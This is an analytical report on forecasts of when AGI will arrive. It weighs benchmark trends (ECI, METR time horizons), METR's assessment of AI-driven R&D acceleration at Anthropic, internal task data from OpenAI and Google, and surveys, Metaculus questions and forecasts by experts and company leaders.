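The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on its release in September 2026, as Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the rate holds, the best model will score about 215 in December 2029 and 245 in December 2031. Astra did better on mathematics, where it scored 170, than on software engineering, where it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

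Since no ECI score corresponds to AGI, forecasters sometimes convert ECI points into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, slightly faster than METR's rate since 2023. This agreement only modestly supports either trend, because both measures weight programming heavily.

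*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures: ECI, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted them to results from earlier models, compared their predictions with the results of later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

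Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the measures. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

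If the pair of straight lines is right, progress sped up once, when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and has been steady since. That supports using a doubling time shorter than 196 days, but gives no reason to expect it to keep shrinking. A hyperbola would give a far earlier date for AGI. Epoch AI could not determine which shape is right, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines on individual measures.

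The answer also depends on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from the effective altruism community, points out that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. Going from 1 hour to 2 is one doubling, and so is going from 16 to 32, but the second adds sixteen times as many hours.

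In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then probably came from this easier range. If so, the 89-day doubling time is too short to extend to longer tasks.

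*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, gives another reason to expect slower growth. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute. Developers could multiply the compute for reinforcement learning several times over without many more chips while its share was small, but once that share is large, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. The essay's median forecast for AGI is still only three years away.

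If the horizon doubled every 89 days for one year and every 196 days after that, it would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 in about two and a half years, the same as with a steady doubling time of 131 days. If the slowdown to 196 days began immediately, reaching 2,000 hours would take 14 months longer.

### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project wants to predict when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, but nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore also uses coding uplift and revenue to estimate how far away AC is.

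Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remaining gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives:

(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

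Counted from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed for AC | 25 | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |

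The choice of target has little effect on the forecast date, which is the main advantage over time horizons. The full AI Futures Model has a median target of 32 instead of 20, which delays AC by less than four months.

The present uplift is much less certain. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of developers, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 on average in an April survey. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement that takes both into account.

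The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to researchers who think progress is slower. The doubling time estimated from the surveys will be too short if employees exaggerate the gain more as they become more enthusiastic, but it is unaffected if they always exaggerate by the same proportion.

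The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' ECI scores, then guess how much it will earn when it reaches AC. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. They expect this growth to slow, and their median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. If a company at AC earned ten times as much as they guess, the forecast date would be 14 to 17 months later.

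Companies report revenue more reliably than engineers estimate their own productivity. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company reserves for customers. A company that kept its best model for its own research could reach AC with surprisingly low sales.

With the three methods combined, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three dates assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's date is six months earlier than the simple calculation, mainly because in the full model AI speeds up research and the gain doubles faster as AC approaches. Lifland's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070. The project has since moved its dates earlier.

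Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for each method himself and all three rely on the same projections of compute and algorithms. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

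### Tests that are tidier than real work

METR's own paper lists several ways in which its tasks are easier than ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes them central to its case against the measure. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, few tasks require it to save a limited resource, and few penalise a mistake heavily. Witkin also criticises the small group of people whose completion times served as the human baseline, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that the growth rate is fairly robust to errors in those times. But the same growth rate may not apply to messier work.

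METR has started to add the missing kinds of work to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models in November 2026. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where they needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

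Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam estimates that the longest real tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows success on much longer tasks rising quickly. The horizon predicted from ECI scores is 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long skilled programmers take, and a specialist in the particular problem might be up to ten times as fast.

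A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, models would reach a given horizon on real work between 1.2 and 2.7 years after reaching it on the benchmark, depending on the doubling time, and forecasters could add that delay to the benchmark date. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, the delay will grow, and dates extrapolated from the benchmark trend will be increasingly too early.

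## What has been observed inside the companies

Public benchmarks can't show what companies do with models they haven't released. In autumn 2026, three developers gave outsiders a partial view. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI handles tasks from their own employees, and these look far less dramatic.

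### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It worked only from records and conversations. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor had the chance to.

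The main measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For unreleased models, which have no launch date, METR could use the day most Anthropic employees gained access. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated its long-run trend at about 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* cites METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the latest year as in the previous two.

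The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks can put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are only slightly harder than the medium ones, a model that starts to solve them has improved less than its score implies.

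The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later growth isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast by comparison. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the frontier. Catching up takes much less compute than leading, so such an acceleration would fade once Anthropic reached the frontier.

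The newer unreleased models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump, as critics could when Anthropic had announced only Mythos Preview. Mythos scored about 5.8 points above the company's older trend, possibly because it was a larger model trained with more compute, while the later Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its technical report on Haiku 5.5. Brinsa notes that they made a lasting change look more plausible. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

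METR's headline figure of "around twice" is a judgement that combines the index with other evidence, much of it unpublished. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Most but not all of the team accepted it, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Even at 1.3, a company would achieve in just over three years what would otherwise take four.

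### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

In one interview that Brinsa recounts, a researcher said staff had often left ideas untested because coding each one could take two days, but with AI's help they now try far more. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI mostly works as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

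In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with emoji reactions and little thought. It had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to a small sample, poor framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

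METR's own survey (2026) produced much lower figures. Respondents thought AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. They also reported working three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value if people spend the extra time on less important work or on things they would not have bothered to produce before.

Records of output don't rely on self-reports, but they can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI used twice as many lines for the same function, the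 eightfold increase would really be fourfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

AI speeds up a company's overall progress much less than it raises its researchers' output. Lifland and colleagues estimate that, if METR is right, AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure is easy to reproduce, since 80% of the 0.9 increase in the index's growth rate is 0.72.

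Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms used to improve threefold. Better algorithms then provided about 41% of the growth in effective compute, in logarithmic terms (ln 3 ÷ ln 15). If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must do all of the accelerating:

required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + 0.7 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.7

Algorithms would have to improve about twentyfold a year instead of threefold. Assuming OpenAI's estimated labour share of 0.67 and no extra compute for experiments, this would take about 4.5 times as much research labour (2.7^(1/0.67)). If algorithms were already improving tenfold a year, it would take about 3.2 times as much.

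This is close to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in April they were getting from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a gain that large very unlikely. The AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Anthropic has better models now, so the gain may have become real by October. Otherwise, some of the acceleration must have come from sources other than AI labour.

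### Whether rising inputs explain it instead

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam, who reports their work, adds that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

The formula for research effort shows why inputs other than AI could matter so much. Give labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, and suppose that over one year AI makes each researcher four times as productive. Epoch AI found Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year. Since each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much compute as a year before, the company would have about six times as much compute:

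research effort = 4^0.55 × 6^0.45 ≈ 2.14 × 2.24 ≈ 4.8

In logarithmic terms, AI would account for 49% of the increase, or 61% if labour's weight were 0.67. Hiring would lower both figures, because some of the extra labour would then be human.

This is a serious objection to crediting AI with all the growth in research effort, but METR's 80% refers to the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, and because ideas get harder to find, a company needs steadily growing research effort just to keep its algorithms improving at the same rate. Compute growth therefore helps explain the acceleration only if it exceeded the earlier trend. If compute grew sixfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would explain a lot of the progress but none of the acceleration.

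METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle whether there was such growth in R&D compute, which also includes experiments. A company can run many more experiments without its final training runs growing any faster. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing how much compute it used for experiments in each quarter since 2024.

New training methods could also be causing the acceleration. The earlier acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models began when AI was doing very little research, so a steeper trend alone is not evidence that AI is improving itself. METR's claim that AI causes most of the current acceleration is plausible given the interviews and the growth in AI use, but the 80% figure has little public support.

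### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it did. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing material, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

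The bottlenecks matter most for a forecast to 2029. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or what changed its mind.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

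Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument has some force, because a follower that knows which methods work can save a lot of compute, but it also applies to nearly everything that would help outsiders judge METR's conclusions. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published much more detail about its own models.

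In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had already lowered its confidence, because its models were doing too well on its most concrete tests for further improvement to show.

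METR examined that document separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis could help to settle the dispute over inputs if it contained new data, but would not help much if it only restated Anthropic's conclusions, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

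### Models ahead of the public ones

METR's assessment mentions three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. By the time outsiders had tested one generation of Claude, Anthropic's researchers could have been working with a later one.

Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says that the recent acceleration in progress shows up only when internal models are included. Zvi acknowledges that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Wildeford adds that companies run AI with vastly more compute than customers can, so the same model can accomplish more inside the company than outside it.

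METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't show that Anthropic will reach AGI first. If Anthropic and a competitor were level today, and Anthropic improved at 1.9 times the old rate while the competitor kept to the old rate, Anthropic would be nearly a year ahead after one year, measured at the competitor's speed. But other developers also use AI in their research and have unreleased models, and if they have sped up equally, Anthropic gains no lead over them. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers, but this doesn't show which of them is faster, because METR offers more than one explanation for the fall.

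### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also published data on how often AI succeeds at the tasks people inside the companies give it. In September OpenAI reported monthly success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths. In November it published a longer, more detailed series using a revised method. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's models are improving.

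Naam's 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google come from these data. He raised the OpenAI figure above the one OpenAI reported to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools, since a model that fails for these reasons might have succeeded at a properly prepared task. The gap between benchmark predictions and real tasks is 41-fold at Google and 33-fold at OpenAI. The prediction in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

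A model that is reliable for only 16 minutes could conceivably double a company's rate of progress. A human assistant whose work needed checking every quarter of an hour could be very useful, particularly one who cost little and worked at any time of day. A researcher who uses AI to implement an idea can read the result and correct it or try again, so an 80% success rate is a strict standard for this purpose. If an attempt takes a minute to start and a few minutes to check, it can be worth making even if it succeeds only a third of the time.

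The task data and METR's assessment may therefore both be right. They also describe different companies, and Anthropic has not published comparable task data. However, the two kinds of evidence have different implications for AGI. AI assistance can speed up research while people still choose the goals and catch the mistakes, but a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to do both without people.

### The AI Futures Project's November revision

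Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. By 10 November the whole group thought SAR likely in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change.

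They used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing research benefit from each additional point | July or December 2027 |
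| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software is enough to sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives two dates because the forecasters ran it both with and without uncertainty in its parameters. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on when AI began to help. If employees' reports are accurate, some of the benefit came early, and the extrapolation puts SAR in December. If AI made no meaningful difference until a year ago, the whole gain came in twelve months, and the same extrapolation puts SAR in July.

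For the last method, the forecasters ran the full AI Futures Model with many combinations of parameters and kept only the simulations that matched METR's findings. The median date for SAR was February 2027, earlier than with the simpler methods. The simulations that passed included further acceleration from automation, and by September 2026 their AI usually matched the research taste of a median human researcher. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of those simulations.

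The six methods in the table give about the same date, but they are not independent because they share much of their evidence. The filter comes directly from METR's assessment, and the extrapolations of uplift and automation use figures reported by Anthropic or its employees. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates move later together.

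The estimate of 1.7 also depends on how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated and how much of that is due to AI, and both are uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, if progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for half of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.2 (1 + 0.5 × 0.4). The forecasters assumed the same speed-up for May, six months earlier. At the high end, if progress is three times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the factor would be 2.6.

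Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Such a surprise can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose, with invented figures, that METR would have reported this result 70% of the time if the speed-up were real and 15% of the time if it were smaller. A forecaster who began at 4% should then move to only about 16%:

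(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 0.16

The forecasters moved much further because they concluded that their model had been too conservative, though they reached no firm conclusion about where the mistake lay. Zvi thinks the evidence was already available, since Anthropic's technical report on Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. Others had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A model that failed to capture an acceleration already under way needs a large correction, but its creators should also be less confident in the corrected dates.

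The data on real tasks are harder to reconcile with SAR in 2027 than with METR's finding. If a SAR had to complete tasks of one working month at 80% reliability, AI's horizon on real tasks would have to grow from 16 minutes to 167 hours, a little over nine doublings. To get there by the end of 2027, it would have to double about every 47 days, nearly twice as fast as METR's shortest estimate for benchmark tasks. If one working day were enough, because the system could divide up projects and check its own work, it would need fewer than five doublings. A doubling time of 89 days would then be just short enough, but Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

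## Surveys, forecasting platforms and the record of past forecasts

Many published dates for AGI come from asking a group of people when they expect it, rather than from a model or a trend line. Each person answers from whatever evidence they find convincing, which can include things that are hard to put into a formula, such as how messy real work is. But the results depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the question.

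### What surveys of researchers give

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and METR reported on Anthropic. The panel includes experts (computer scientists, economists and policy researchers) and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Under the same assumption, the experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Without that assumption, their chance by 2039 is about 20%, and their chance by 2031 must be lower.

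AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied. After AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. They gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

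The sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. That may make the date later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased models but have a financial interest in rapid progress, so a sample with more of them wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

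A smaller, more recent poll by the news site Cybernews gave much earlier dates. It surveyed 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already exists or will within five years. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views.

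Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained on. "A wide range" is a much easier test than AI Impacts' "every task", and some people would say current models already pass it.

### How much of the spread comes from wording

The clearest example is in AI Impacts' own survey, where the date for even odds that all occupations could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do the tasks that make up every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio. The surveyed researchers' beliefs about technology can't explain it, unless they understood "every task" more narrowly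 than it was written.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions into one estimate. It also finds evidence that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations, so readers who know only the 2042 figure have seen the earlier of the survey's two answers. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition stays the same, different ways of asking about it can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

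Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after reaching that level. His forecast is therefore about 2034 for AI that can do office work, but the 2040s for AI that is doing a large part of it.

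### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to join, has two long-running questions about AGI. To count as "general AI", a system must pass a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model Ferrari, according to the blog Forecasting AI Futures. The question on "weakly general AI" has easier tests and doesn't require a robot.

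80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the test for general AI is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. An AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail to build the car. The article also argues that the test is too lenient because it doesn't cover long projects or original scientific ideas, so an AI could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

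| Question | When forecast | Median date | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 years |
| Weakly general AI | October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 years |
| Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 years |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 years |
| General AI | August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
| General AI | July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

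The rows on weakly general AI come from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user called Anthony opened in 2020, and from a later Metaculus list of questions. For a year and a half, the median stayed about two years away. Some of this shift to later dates is to be expected, because each month without AGI rules out the earliest dates. A forecaster who always gave a 3% chance of AGI in the coming month would always have a median about two years ahead.

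In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by September 2025. It did not arrive by then, and ruling out those dates alone would have moved the median forecast to roughly early 2028. The actual median in October 2025 was a few months earlier than that, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about progress even though their median date had moved later.

Between February and August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved 27 months later, more than the passage of six months can explain. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741 over the same period, so some of the change may reflect new participants rather than people changing their minds.

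80,000 Hours also suspects that people who forecast on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, another project asked 33 superforecasters about the general AI definition, and their median forecast was only a 25% chance that it would be met by 2048. But they answered before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to forecast earlier dates.

### Individual forecasts in November 2026

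Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, if developers don't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes two reasons why Christiano changed his view. AI had performed very well on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

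If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the cumulative chance would reach 70% after three years. That extension is only an illustration, and Christiano doesn't claim much precision. In a set of public lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says he has no quantitative model of an AI takeover and no similar past events to count, so any probability is a subjective opinion. He also says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting progress to be slower than it was. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

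Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 a little below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will at least match the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). That is close to the definition of TED-AI.

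These forecasts are a decade or two earlier than those of the institute's panel. Question wording explains only a small part of the difference. Timing explains more, since the panel answered six months earlier. The individuals' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were reacting to the same METR assessment in the same few weeks and some of them had been discussing it with one another.

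### Dates from company leaders

The heads of AI companies tend to give early dates for AGI. If people believe AGI is a year or two away, the companies can more easily raise money, hire researchers and sign customers. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Elon Musk of xAI had predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

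According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Musk later moved his date to the end of 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, giving about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. TechBullion isn't a very reliable source, since the same article gives the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047.

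Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. No major developer claimed to have built it that year, and the Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "No".

Forecasts from people at the companies deserve some weight, because they see models before anyone else does. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) argues that if nobody at an AI company thought an Automated Coder (AC) was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some of their researchers do expect one is at least weak evidence. The argument works better for researchers than for chief executives, because someone who expected AGI in 2050 would be less likely to start a company to build it now and would have more trouble finding investors.

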